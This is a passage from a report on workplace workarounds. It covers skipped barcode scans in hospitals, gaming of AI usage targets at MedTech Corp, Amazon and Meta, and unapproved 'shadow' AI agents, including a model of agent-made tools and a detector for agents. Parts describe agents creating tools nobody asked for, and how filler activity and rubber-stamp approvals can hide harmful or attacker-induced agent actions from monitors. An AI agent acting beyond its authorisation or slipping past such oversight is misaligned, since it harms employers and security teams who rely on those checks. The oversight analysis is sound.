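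The workarounds may not have caused all of those extra errors, because a heavy workload could lead to both. A nurse in a hurry might skip the scan and separately forget a drug. The 2020 analysis found workarounds in 85 per cent of administrations on shifts with six or more patients per nurse, against 45 per cent on shifts with five or fewer. They were also more common in the evening. The researchers' published plan adjusted for the hospital, the ward, the time of the round and the number of drugs per patient, but not for the number of patients per nurse.

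Most of the errors (78 per cent) were omissions, in which the patient never got the drug. A nurse who forgets a drug won't scan it either. If the researchers counted that missing scan as a workaround, some of the association between workarounds and errors reflects forgotten drugs and not any danger in skipping a scan. Another 8 per cent of errors involved giving a drug that nobody had ordered, which scanning is well suited to prevent.

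The Dutch study gives good evidence that errors are concentrated where workarounds occur, but weaker evidence that stopping the workarounds would prevent the errors. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest having pharmacy technicians give the drugs, and testing this in trials that randomly assign whole groups. Such a trial could show whether workarounds and errors fall together, but it would still have to separate the effect of better scanning from that of a lighter workload.

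### Drugs that nobody could scan

In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at why nurses depart from the procedure. They watched 44 nurses give 884 medications to 213 patients on two wards of a Norwegian hospital, and found deviations from hospital policy in more than half of observations. Failures in the scanning tasks affected 66 per cent of patients when nurses prepared the drugs and 71 per cent when they gave them. The study's count of deviations includes plain mistakes, such as putting the wrong dose in a patient's drawer, as well as workarounds.

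Nurses did not scan 259 of the drugs (29 per cent), mostly because 196 of them had no barcode. They scanned 91 per cent of the drugs that had one. They did not scan 20 per cent of the wristbands, partly because the scanner was wired to a laptop on a bulky cart, which nurses often left in the corridor when they had only one or two drugs to give. More training would not have fixed the missing barcodes or the bulky cart.

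Some nurses did choose not to scan. Several admitted that they didn't use the equipment every day, and some said they were using it only because someone was watching, so scanning rates were probably lower when no one was. The hospital could not easily have checked, because its system offered no override logs or scanning statistics.

Scanning also stopped nurses from giving a wrong drug to 11 of the 213 patients. In each case, someone had put the wrong item in the patient's drawer, and the mismatch appeared when the nurse scanned it.

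### Fewer errors despite the workarounds

A study at a Rotterdam hospital is a stronger test of whether scanning helps when many nurses don't do it. In *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021) observed drug rounds on six wards before and after the hospital introduced drug scanning. Afterwards, nurses scanned the patient in 13.6 per cent of administrations and the drug in 55.9 per cent. Even so, the share of administrations with an error fell from 19.5 to 15.8 per cent. Potentially harmful errors fell much further, from 44 in 1,490 administrations to five in 1,630.

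The improvement cannot all be attributed to scanning. At the same time, the hospital introduced a machine that packed drugs in single, labelled doses, and the study had no comparison group of wards without these changes. The second round of observations also came almost two years after the first.

Comparing scanned and unscanned drugs within the second period avoids some of these problems. The error rate was 13.0 per cent for scanned drugs and 19.5 per cent for unscanned ones, and all five potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs. Omissions distort this comparison too, because 30 of the 33 were among the unscanned drugs. Without omissions, the rates are roughly 13 and 16 per cent, which still favours scanning. Scanning did not improve how nurses gave the drugs, such as how fast they ran an infusion, which a barcode can't show.

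Most other studies also found that scanning helps. Jessurun and colleagues report that most earlier studies found reductions of 30 to 60 per cent, compared with about a fifth in Rotterdam, and suggest that low compliance may have weakened the effect. *Information technology and medication safety* (van der Veen, 2018) cites a review with more mixed results, in which errors fell significantly in three studies and rose in one. At four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts in one year, or nearly four for every 1,000 times a nurse gave a drug or identified a patient.

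Each scan is a separate check, so scanning can help even when nurses often skip it. A nurse who scans a tablet at one bed can catch a mistake there even if she skipped the scan at the previous bed.

### From doses to agent actions

Records of agent oversight have the same problem. If Marta approves 300 merges, the log will contain 300 approvals, whether she compared the two firms each time or clicked without reading. Tom's password, much like the barcode on the doorjamb, lets the system record a person as involved when he wasn't there. An employer that audits only the log could conclude that its safeguard is working. The hospital researchers found out what was happening by watching people work.

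The causes probably apply to overseeing AI agents too. The hospital evidence supports Alter's view that workarounds usually begin with an obstacle, and nurses could not fix many of the obstacles themselves. If an approval prompt shows Marta two customer numbers but not the names and addresses behind them, she can't make the check properly however conscientious she is, just as a nurse can't scan a drug that has no barcode. Koppel and colleagues recommend making the policy easier to follow than to work around, and warn that adding rules may not reduce workarounds.

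The benefits of scanning are less certain to carry over to AI agents. A nurse scans two barcodes, and the computer compares them with an order that a doctor wrote separately. With an approval prompt, the person has to make the comparison. Marta has no equivalent of the doctor's order to show which of the company's customers are really the same firm, so she has to work it out from the records. The Rotterdam results are therefore better evidence for safeguards where software checks an agent's action against an independently set limit, such as a list of permitted tools, than for approval prompts.

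Agents also act much faster than nurses. The nurses in Norway gave 884 medications in just over 32 hours of observation, or about one every two minutes, and had to walk to each patient. An agent can take hundreds of actions in the time a nurse needs for a few patients. Each scan a nurse skipped put one dose at risk. If Marta grants a standing permission for merges, she removes the check from all 300, including the 20 that would join the wrong firms.

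## Usage targets and the activity staff produce to meet them

Hospital logs recorded scans even when nothing had been checked. A usage dashboard can mislead an employer in a similar way, and this becomes more likely once the employer judges staff by its numbers. Some employees then produce manufactured usage, activity meant to satisfy the measure rather than get work done. Technology companies call this "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes and that AI companies charge for.

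### Why a usage count stops being informative

If nobody checks how often Marta uses the agent, she uses it when she expects it to help, so 40 uses in a month suggest that she thought it was worth the trouble about 40 times. If her manager starts asking why she isn't at 200, he learns much less from her count, because she can reach 200 by making requests she doesn't need.

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. In their model, an employee divides her time among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. She spends each hour where it will bring her the most, so a bonus for the measured task draws time away from the unmeasured one, even if the employer values both. For example, they wrote that paying teachers by test scores may lead them to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. They concluded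 that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. Sometimes a fixed salary works best, provided people will do a reasonable amount of the other work without a bonus.

An employer can easily count the queries staff send to an AI system. It is much harder to tell whether a query was worth sending, whether the employee checked the answer, or what else she could have done with the time.

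In a simplified version of Marta's choice, let *b* be the benefit she expects from a query, *c* the effort it takes, and *r* the value to her of getting one query closer to the target. Without a target, she sends the query if *b* > *c*. With one, she sends it if *b* + *r* > *c*, so the target adds queries she would otherwise have thought not worth the effort. Pasting in yesterday's question again has no benefit, but it takes so little effort that even a small *r* is enough.

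The main argument for a target is that Marta may be wrong about *b*, especially if she has never tried the tool. But *r* falls to zero once she reaches the target, so she has no reason to continue unless the next query is useful in itself.

### Two hundred queries a month

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied an employer that set this kind of target, a large medical-device company with branches across China that they call MedTech Corp. On 1 March 2025 the company gave its non-production staff, such as salespeople, engineers and administrators, an AI assistant that answered questions using its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could get a customer profile and a sales pitch in about ten minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand. Even so, only 14.8 per cent of staff had sent at least one query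 by the end of the month.

On 31 March the chief executive's office told all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target got a formal warning the first time. Repeated failures brought a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. The assistant showed each employee a running total of their queries.

The researchers had the text and time of every query, so they could see both whether and how people met the target. In 12 per cent of the months in which an employee used the assistant, that employee made exactly 200 queries. In 95 per cent, the total was 220 or less, although that includes people who stopped well short of the target. Totals would be unlikely to cluster at 200 if employees asked questions only when they had them. Many also made their queries late in the month. Each working day in the first half of a month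 accounted for about 3 per cent of that month's queries, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for each of the last few days.

The content of the queries suggests the same thing. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already sent that month. They used a language model to sort queries by relevance to the employee's job, and its labels agreed closely with those of three people who read a random sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query target, 31 per cent of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. Off-task queries included a question about whether air-frying deep-sea fish destroys its omega-3 and a request for a groom's wedding speech.

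That 31 per cent is an approximate measure of manufactured usage. Some people would have asked personal questions even without a target, and others may have repeated a query in the hope of a better answer. But the method misses anyone who reworded an old question or asked about the company's products without needing to know. The undercount is probably larger than the overcount, since a work-related question is no harder to invent than a personal one.

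### What disappeared when the target fell

After three months, branches reported that employees found it difficult and time-consuming to produce 200 queries. Headquarters cut the target to 100 without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline that needed confirming. Nineteen branches switched in July 2025 and eight more by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old target.

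The confusion let the researchers compare the change in each branch's usage after it switched with the change over the same period in branches still at 200. Anything that affected the whole company, such as a holiday, should cancel out. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the branches would have followed similar trends without the switch, and nothing in their earlier usage suggests otherwise.

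The lower target reduced usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30 per cent of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26 of those 29. Other work-related queries fell by fewer than three, a drop that could easily be due to chance. People still aimed for the target, and 11 per cent of active months ended on exactly 100 queries. But in a quarter of active months employees went past 110, so more people were using the assistant beyond what the firm required.

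The estimate for work-related queries is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a loss of 14 a month to a gain of seven. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimated loss grew to almost nine, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 73 per cent of the total fall. Employees who had finished at least one month within 20 queries of the old target sent about 20 fewer work-related queries a month, while everyone else sent about 14 more. Some of the lost queries may have been useful and others filler that looked like work.

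Gong and colleagues could measure performance only for salespeople, more than 500 of them in eight branches. Monthly sales rose by about 7 per cent after the cut, with a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15 per cent, and the result did not depend on any one branch. The increase is surprisingly large, because these employees sent only about 30 fewer queries a month. At three minutes each, that would save an hour and a half, or less than 1 per cent of their working time. The researchers raise the possibility that, before the cut, the rush to meet the target at the end of the month had crowded out sales work. Branches that acted on the memo promptly may also have been improving in other ways. The study is good evidence that the lower target did not harm sales, but weaker evidence for a gain of any particular size.

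### What the mandate achieved

The same study also gives good evidence for mandates. The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose from 14.8 per cent at the end of March to 46 per cent at the end of April and 59.1 per cent at the end of June. An employee who had never tried the assistant could not know that it would save her half an hour before a hospital visit. Even under the 200-query target, 69 per cent of queries were work-related and not exact repeats.

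About twice as many employees first used the assistant in April, its second month, as in March. The mandate probably caused much of that increase, although some people would have tried the assistant in April anyway, and the researchers had no comparison group because the firm introduced the mandate everywhere at once. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, argues more generally in Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, but he also criticises companies for rewarding sheer use.

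Trying a tool a few times can correct a mistaken belief about how useful it is, but the two-hundredth query of the month is much less likely to. A modest target might therefore bring in most of the new users with less filler. In the branches that cut their target to 100, first-time use rose briefly instead of falling. Gong and colleagues caution that a target can also be too low to get people past the effort of learning, and they can't tell from their data which level is best.

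### From extra questions to extra actions

MedTech Corp's tool was an assistant, not an agent, so a needless question about air fryers wasted some time and computing power but didn't change a customer record. An employee who uses an agent just to meet a usage target may set off real actions.

Amazon is the best-known example. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* (May 2026), the company wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards. In the preceding weeks, it had started to roll out MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that act on an employee's behalf. These agents can sort email, use the messaging program Slack and start deployments of new software.

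Some employees said colleagues were using MeshClaw for unnecessary tasks to increase their token totals. Amazon had told staff that the totals would not count in performance evaluations, but several believed managers were looking at them anyway. These anonymous accounts are good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but nobody measured how common it was. The accounts also don't show whether the unnecessary tasks changed anything important or only, say, summarised old emails.

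Soon afterwards, Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked employees by their use of Kiro, its in-house coding tool. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes how Amazon had urged its engineers to use Kiro instead of outside products. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reports that some staff admitted cheating to climb the ranking. One had cheated after management complained that they weren't using AI enough.

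Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that a group of employees had recently created KiroRank to raise awareness of AI. The company said the dashboard was never a formal or approved tool and was not meant to encourage use for its own sake. It also said that it neither requires teams to use AI tools nor tracks their use, although it measures tokens to understand cost and efficiency. Internally, it announced that the dashboard had achieved its purpose. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the dashboard had created extra costs and asked them not to use AI for the sake of it, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

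Amazon's denial of a mandate is hard to reconcile with the reported 80 per cent target, though both could be accurate if the target applies to developers as a group and no individual has to meet it. An employee whose manager has criticised her for using AI too little may still see the target as a mandate.

The Decoder reports that Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", meaning AI-generated code that is useful. This is closer to what the company wants than a token count, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem remains if the measure misses something important. For example, developers could deploy more code while spending less time testing it.

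At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the company's 250 heaviest token users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Total use on the leaderboard passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*), and some employees ran agents for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard came down two days after the press reported on it. Meta said the employee decided to remove it without being asked by the company. No one has published a breakdown of those tokens into useful and needless work, as Gong and colleagues did for queries, so we can't tell from the total how much of the usage was manufactured.

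Token use is an especially poor thing to reward because an agent can spend almost any number of tokens on one task. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents worked on software problems under instructions either to use as many tokens as possible or to get correct results at the lowest cost. The agents aiming for correct results used far fewer tokens and did slightly better. The simulation shows that a high token count need not mean better work, but it can't show how employees would respond to such a reward, because the agents were following explicit instructions.

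Employers have since become more worried about the bills. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting how much AI their staff could use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites several similar reports, including an October CNBC story on a memo about Amazon engineers being pickier in their use of AI. A cap makes filler less attractive, but it could also discourage employees from using tokens to have an agent check its work.

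### Refusal and minimal use

Some employees respond to a mandate by using the tool as little as possible, or not at all. In April 2026 Fortune claimed in a headline that 80 per cent of white-collar workers "outright refuse adoption mandates". The story, Lichtenberg (2026), *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, is based on a survey by WalkMe, which sells software to help employees use other software.

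WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) covers 2,050 employees and 1,700 senior leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 staff. WalkMe's press release *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) also includes the two figures that Fortune combined: 54 per cent of workers had bypassed AI tools and completed tasks by hand at least once in the past 30 days, and a further 33 per cent had not used AI at all. Fortune's story describes the total, 87 per cent, as roughly eight in ten workers avoiding or rejecting AI.

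Neither figure measures refusal of a mandate. Marta would count towards the 54 per cent if she used the agent every day but once corrected an address herself because it was quicker. The full report doesn't print the survey question. It describes more than half of workers as abandoning their "enterprise tools", a term that can include software without AI. The 33 per cent may include people whose employers never asked them to use AI. WalkMe writes of this group, "They're not resisting. They haven't been reached." More than half of the surveyed workers used AI at least weekly, which would be impossible if 80 per cent refused to use it.

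The press release's phrase "outright rejection" also exaggerates the results, and WalkMe profits when employers worry about unused software. The reasons workers gave in the full report are more informative. Thirty-seven per cent skipped AI because it interrupted their workflow and they had to move data by hand. Among those who had abandoned approved tools, 30 per cent said the tool didn't understand their task. In Alter's theory, workarounds start from obstacles like these. Lichtenberg instead suggests that workers fear what will happen if AI works too well, but WalkMe's report has no figures on that.

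The MedTech Corp case is better evidence of what happens under an actual mandate. After three months, with warnings and fines in place, about 41 per cent of employees had never sent the assistant a query. Gong and colleagues don't report these employees' reasons or how many of them the firm fined. Some may have objected to the assistant, while others may have been on leave or had a branch manager who didn't enforce the rule.

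Employees can also appear to be keeping up with AI without using it much. In a separate survey by WalkMe, 33 per cent said they had pretended to be more skilled with AI than they were. The share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2 per cent in 2025 to 28.3 per cent in 2026, so such pretence may be becoming less common as people gain experience.

### What manufactured usage does to oversight

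The strongest evidence is that usage dashboards overstate adoption, because Gong and colleagues measured the filler directly. MedTech Corp's usage count would also have made adoption appear to fall in the branches that cut their target, even though they lost little useful activity. An employer with an agent could make a more dangerous mistake by concluding from high usage that staff have learned to supervise the agent, and then removing some checks. Many of those employees might have practised mainly on tasks whose results they never read.

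Manufactured usage probably also takes up reviewers' attention, though neither the MedTech Corp study nor the reporting on Amazon measured this. Suppose a reviewer in Marta's company has time to check 50 agent actions a week. If the agents take 500 actions that week, 20 of them harmful, a random sample of 50 will include two harmful ones on average. If staff add 500 needless but harmless actions, a sample of the same size will include only one on average.

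Filler actions also make the signs of careless approval harder to interpret. If Marta rejects 20 of 300 proposed merges, her rejection rate is 6.7 per cent. If she then approves 300 harmless filler actions, the rate halves to 3.3 per cent. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but Marta's rate can fall this way even if she reviews merges as carefully as before.

Filler could also hide unusual activity, though this is again an inference. Suppose an agent in the accounts office normally takes 100 actions a day and the security team gets an alert at 300. Once staff are running extra tasks, 300 becomes a normal day, so the team raises the threshold to 900 to avoid constant false alarms. If an attacker then tricks an agent into copying 500 customer records, that would no longer trigger an alert. A team that watches for specific actions, such as copying records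 in bulk, would be less affected. It could also filter out exact repeats.

The needless actions can also go wrong. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times they worried about MeshClaw's permission to act for its users, since an agent could make errors or do something nobody intended. One was terrified by its default security settings and would not let it run on its own. But an employee who wants a higher token total has a reason to let the agent run unsupervised, because an agent that waits for approval uses fewer tokens than one that runs all night.

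## Agents the employer has not approved

MedTech Corp and Amazon could count only what their staff did in the companies' own AI tools. Employees can take company work to an AI product that their employer hasn't approved, where most of the company's safeguards don't apply. Employers write lists of approved tools to prevent this, but some staff don't follow them. Researchers began studying why staff use unapproved software years before anyone could put an AI agent on a work laptop.

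### What shadow IT research found

Shadow IT often starts because employees need something sooner than the IT department can supply it, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which summarises more than a decade of research on the subject. The paper adds that cloud services and personal devices have made new tools very easy to get, and that the people who adopt them are rarely malicious. Tom would be a typical case if he paid for his own agent because the company's agent kept failing at his work.

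Shadow IT can also be useful. An employee who finds a better tool gets her work done and shows the company what its approved tool lacks, so some researchers recommend channelling such experiments instead of suppressing them. The university script that prepared a large transaction log for Copilot was this kind of shadow IT. But nobody in the company protects a system they don't know about. A provider that has no contract with the company may hold the system's data, and the company can't meet its legal duties for a system it has never listed.

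Chief information officers "vastly" underestimate the extent of shadow IT, according to a systematic review of 107 studies that Canale and Soulis cite. One likely reason is that they rely on lists of approved systems, and the people who could correct those lists have reasons to keep quiet.

Another study in their summary traced what happened to 27 shadow systems after someone found them. Companies phased them out, replaced them, or kept them with either the IT department or the business department in charge. Tom's company would first have to find his agent. It could then shut the agent down, move its work to the approved agent, have IT take it over, or let the accounts office run it under agreed rules.

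### What changes when the tool can act

A public chatbot can expose company data, but it can't change the company's systems. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung stopped its staff from using generative AI in 2023 because some of them had given confidential source code to a public chatbot. The chatbot couldn't edit the copy of the code on Samsung's own computers.

An agent on Tom's laptop can edit whatever Tom can edit. Once he connects it to the customer database, it can merge records, change addresses and email customers under his login. The company has had no say in which of these actions need an approval prompt, so the agent follows the settings that Tom chose or its maker supplied.

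Agents also create software. If Tom asks for a list of returned mail every Monday, his agent might write a script and schedule it to run each week. The script could still be running long after he has cancelled his subscription and forgotten about it. Canale and Soulis call such by-products second-order shadow IT, meaning software that nobody chose, created by an agent that an employee did choose. The by-products may include small programs called MCP servers, which connect agents to tools such as databases and run with the permissions of the user's account. A by-product that uses a language model to decide what to do may make more tools without anyone asking.

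The customer database logs each merge under Tom's name, just as it did when Marta borrowed his password. The company's agent log, where a security team would look for an agent's mistakes, has no record of the merges. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap with unapproved chatbots at Australian infrastructure operators. Because staff rarely keep a record of these chats, an organisation may be unable to work out later how staff produced a document, which data they used or who is accountable for it.

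Some safeguards still work. Tom's agent can't merge records if Tom can't, so limits on employees' access also limit agents that nobody has approved. A colleague who compares customer records with the returned mail could also find a bad merge by Tom's agent, as long as her sample includes records it changed.

### What employees admit to

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, is the largest survey on the subject, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. KPMG helped pay for the research, but the university team carried it out independently.

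Among employees who use AI at work, 44 per cent said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines, and 61 per cent said they had avoided revealing when they used it. Both figures include people who answered "rarely" when asked how often they did these things. Without them, the figures fall to 31 and 42 per cent. As shares of all employees, including the 27 per cent who never use AI at work, the first two figures become about 32 and 45 per cent.

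Neither figure measures the use of unapproved tools. Marta could use only the approved agent and still break a policy by giving it payment data it isn't supposed to have, or let her manager believe she wrote a letter that the agent wrote.

Seventy per cent of employees who use AI said they used free public tools, compared with 42 per cent who used tools from their employer (people could choose both). Only 34 per cent of employees reported a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 6 per cent reported a ban. Another 41 per cent said there was no policy, and 19 per cent didn't know. More than half of those who use AI had done so at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it. Under Haag and Eckhardt's definition, software is shadow IT if the organisation hasn't explicitly approved it, so many of the employees who used public tools were probably using shadow AI without breaking any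 rule.

The most important figure for security may be the 48 per cent who had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, to a public AI tool. The researchers warn that all these figures may be too low, because people can be reluctant to admit to bad behaviour even in an anonymous survey.

Younger employees, higher earners and people with AI training reported more inappropriate or complacent use of AI, even after the researchers controlled for how often each person used it. Some may have formed habits before their employers wrote any guidelines, and others may feel they know enough to decide for themselves. If the same is true of agents, the employees most able to set one up may also be the least inclined to ask permission.

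### Why employees hide their use of AI

Employees may hide their use of AI to gain an advantage or because they fear how their employer will respond. In a survey by Ivanti, an IT software company, nearly a third of workers kept their AI use secret from their employer (Fortune, 2025). The most common reason, given by 36 per cent, was to have a "secret advantage" over colleagues, while 30 per cent feared losing their jobs. Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne research, told HR Grapevine (2025) that people feel they have to use AI to keep up, and that they hide it if their employer prohibits it.

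Employees can have these motives even in a company that demands AI use. Marta's manager may want 200 queries a month, but Marta may still want to hide from him that an agent now does most of her job in a morning. She could run needless tasks on the approved agent to meet her target while an unapproved one does the real work. The dashboard would then overstate her use of the approved agent and miss the unapproved one.

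Employers may not realise how much AI use their staff hide. In a survey by the software company Slingshot, 45 per cent of employees hid or avoided disclosing their AI use, while 60 per cent of employers believed their staff were honest about it. HRD's *Hidden AI at work exposes urgent need for transparency* presents these figures as a contradiction, but the employees and employers may not come from the same companies. If 55 per cent of employees are open about their AI use, many of those employers could be right about their own staff. Matching each employer with its own employees would make the comparison more convincing.

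### Why the published figures differ so much

Estimates of shadow AI use vary widely. A 2026 Lenovo survey of 6,000 full-time employees at large organisations found that between one-fifth and one-third used AI "outside the influence and governance of the IT function", according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. A 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people found that 78 per cent of AI users brought their own AI tools to work.

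These figures can all be correct because they count different things. Suppose an office has 100 employees, and 75 of them use AI. Of those 75, 58 have used a tool of their own at least once, 33 have broken a rule about AI, and 20 do most of their AI work in tools the IT department doesn't manage. A survey could report that 77 per cent of AI users bring their own tools, that 44 per cent of AI users break the rules, or that 20 per cent of employees work outside IT's control.

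Figures for unapproved use also depend on the period measured. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. This can't be compared directly with the Melbourne figures, which include people who broke a policy only rarely. Employees may also disagree with their IT department about what counts as approved, particularly if nobody has told them.

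Many of these surveys have a commercial sponsor. Microsoft sells an approved alternative to the tools that employees bring from home, and Lenovo sells the computers and services that help an IT department manage AI. Such sponsors have a reason to choose a broad definition or lead with the most alarming result, though that doesn't make their figures wrong. The Melbourne survey is more useful because Gillespie and colleagues published their questions and the full range of answers, so readers can exclude the "rarely" responses.

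### Chatbots are common, but agents are harder to count

Most of these surveys don't separate chatbots from agents. Someone who asked ChatGPT to shorten an email and someone who connected an agent to the customer database would both count as using AI.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, did ask about the difference. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 organisations that run communications, energy or water services. All but one organisation had seen unapproved AI use, and one participant estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people did this. Staff mostly used chatbots to write, summarise and look things up, and some used AI to help write code.

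Approved tools reduced this use but didn't end it. One participant said staff were already using ChatGPT by the time the organisation had a policy, and kept using it afterwards. Others kept using outside tools because the approved one, usually Copilot, couldn't do something they needed. Some managers tolerated shadow AI as a stopgap. One planned to block it only after staff had a company version, and another expected to get rid of people's own subscriptions once Copilot arrived.

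None of the participants reported any unapproved agents. One described the unapproved use of AI as "very casual shadow AI", with nobody secretly building agents. This is some evidence that such agents were rare in these closely regulated organisations, but it rests on what managers had noticed. But participants also said that some administrators could install anything and did so without asking. At one organisation, staff had built their own systems for answering questions from documents, and managers found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Managers may therefore never hear about an agent that someone sets up only for their own use.

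Canale and Soulis cite measurements from software developers' computers, where agents are more common. A security vendor examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found at least one MCP server in 50.8 per cent of them, including servers missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor also estimates that security teams see only about a third of the AI in their organisations. But companies may have approved some of these servers, the vendor sells tools for finding what security teams have missed, and developers are unlike most office staff. Nobody has yet published a reliable estimate of how many employees use unapproved agents.

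A company can also end up with unapproved AI without anyone installing it. Participants in the CSIRO study complained that suppliers had switched on new AI features in approved software, sometimes mentioning them only in small print. Staff then tried these features before anyone had assessed them. One participant described how AI analysis could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. Similarly, if a company approved an email program that could only draft replies, the program would stay on the approved list even if it later gained the ability to send them by itself.

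Participants described the harm so far as minor. Some organisations had found staff uploading engineering drawings, commercial information or code that contained personal data, and one had received more than 1,300 alerts from its data-protection software in a month. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worry that a lack of serious incidents makes managers more tolerant of risky habits, much as approving a prompt without reading it seems harmless when nothing goes wrong.

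In IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered a data breach, one in five reported a breach involving shadow AI. Breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average, but those organisations may also have had weaker security in other ways, so shadow AI may not account for the whole difference.

### When unapproved tools make more tools

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make shadow IT grow much faster, and they use a simple model to show when this would happen. They start with ordinary shadow IT. Suppose 100 employees together adopt five unapproved tools a month, and each month 5 per cent of the existing ones disappear because the company retires them or people stop using them. The total will rise until it reaches 100 tools, when the five that disappear each month cancel out the five new ones.

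With agents, some of the tools can create tools themselves. The number of unapproved tools next month, *X*ₜ₊₁, is then:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X*ₜ + *ρA*ₜ

Here *X*ₜ is the number of unapproved tools this month and *A*ₜ is the number of employees using unapproved agents. Each of these employees creates *ρ* new tools a month. A share *δ* of existing tools disappears each month. A share *φ* of existing tools is agentic, meaning that they can make more tools, and each of these makes *σ* a month.

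If *σφ* is larger than *δ*, existing tools produce new ones faster than old ones disappear, and the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents. If *σφ* is smaller than *δ* and the number of employees using agents stays at *A*, the total levels off at *ρA*/(*δ* − *σφ*).

Suppose 100 employees start using unapproved agents and each creates one tool every two months, which adds 50 tools a month. One in five tools is agentic and makes another tool every two months, so *σφ* is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If 5 per cent of tools disappear each month, the total grows by 5 per cent a month on top of the 50 that employees add. Starting from zero, the company would have about 800 unapproved tools after one year and 4,800 after three.

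If 15 per cent disappear each month, the total reaches about 460 after one year and 840 after three, and eventually levels off at 1,000, still ten times the total in the example without agents. Finding and retiring tools can stop the exponential growth, but the company would also have to reduce how many tools people and agents create. It could do this by offering a good approved agent or limiting what employees' accounts can do.

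The model's assumptions allow exponential growth, but Canale and Soulis say it doesn't predict what will happen in a real company. Nobody has measured *σ*, the rate at which agent-made tools create further tools without a person asking. It may be close to zero. A script that lists returned mail every Monday can do its job without writing another script, and even a small agent that sorts email may do only that for years. Computing costs and a shortage of useful tasks would also slow growth eventually.

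The model's assumption that a company retires a fixed share of its unapproved tools may be too optimistic, because it means the number retired rises with the total. A two-person security team might be able to investigate only 30 tools a month, whether there are 200 or 2,000. As the total grew, the team would retire a smaller share, and a company that started well below the threshold could still pass it.

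The model also counts every tool equally. A thousand scripts that format reports may matter less than one agent that can email every customer. For a company deciding where to look first, what a tool can access probably matters more than how many tools there are.

### Looking for agents on company laptops

People stop using some tools on their own, but a company has to find a tool before it can choose to retire it. Canale and Soulis therefore built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows computers. Once an hour, it looks for evidence of an agent, such as a program that connects to a known AI service and also runs commands on the computer. It also checks what software is installed and how the user has set it up. The detector doesn't read what people write or block anything. If it finds an agent, the user must acknowledge a notice about the company's policy.

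A detector can't identify agents by their behaviour alone, because ordinary software does similar things. When a programmer installs a new component, for example, the installer may download files and run commands much as an agent would. To test this problem, Canale and Soulis gave each of three artificial agents a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. A rule based only on how programs run and whether they connect to a service can't distinguish an agent from its twin.

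The test of Agent Detector used 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, including the three twins. In five rounds on one laptop with an ordinary user's rights, it found each of the 12 agents in most rounds, although it found two of them in only three of the five. It flagged none of the harmless programs. Two simpler detectors that looked only at behaviour found nine and ten of the agents, and each wrongly flagged four harmless programs, including all three twins.

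The detector's good results came under favourable conditions. Canale and Soulis had already corrected it after earlier versions failed some of the same tests, and they ran each scan soon after an agent had started. An hourly scan can easily miss an agent that works in short bursts. In 40 scans at random moments, they found an intermittently active agent 15 times. They ran too few test cases, all on one machine, to estimate what share of agents the detector would find across a company.

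A positive result can also be misleading. On one researcher's laptop, two background services counted as active agents even when nobody was using the programs they belonged to.

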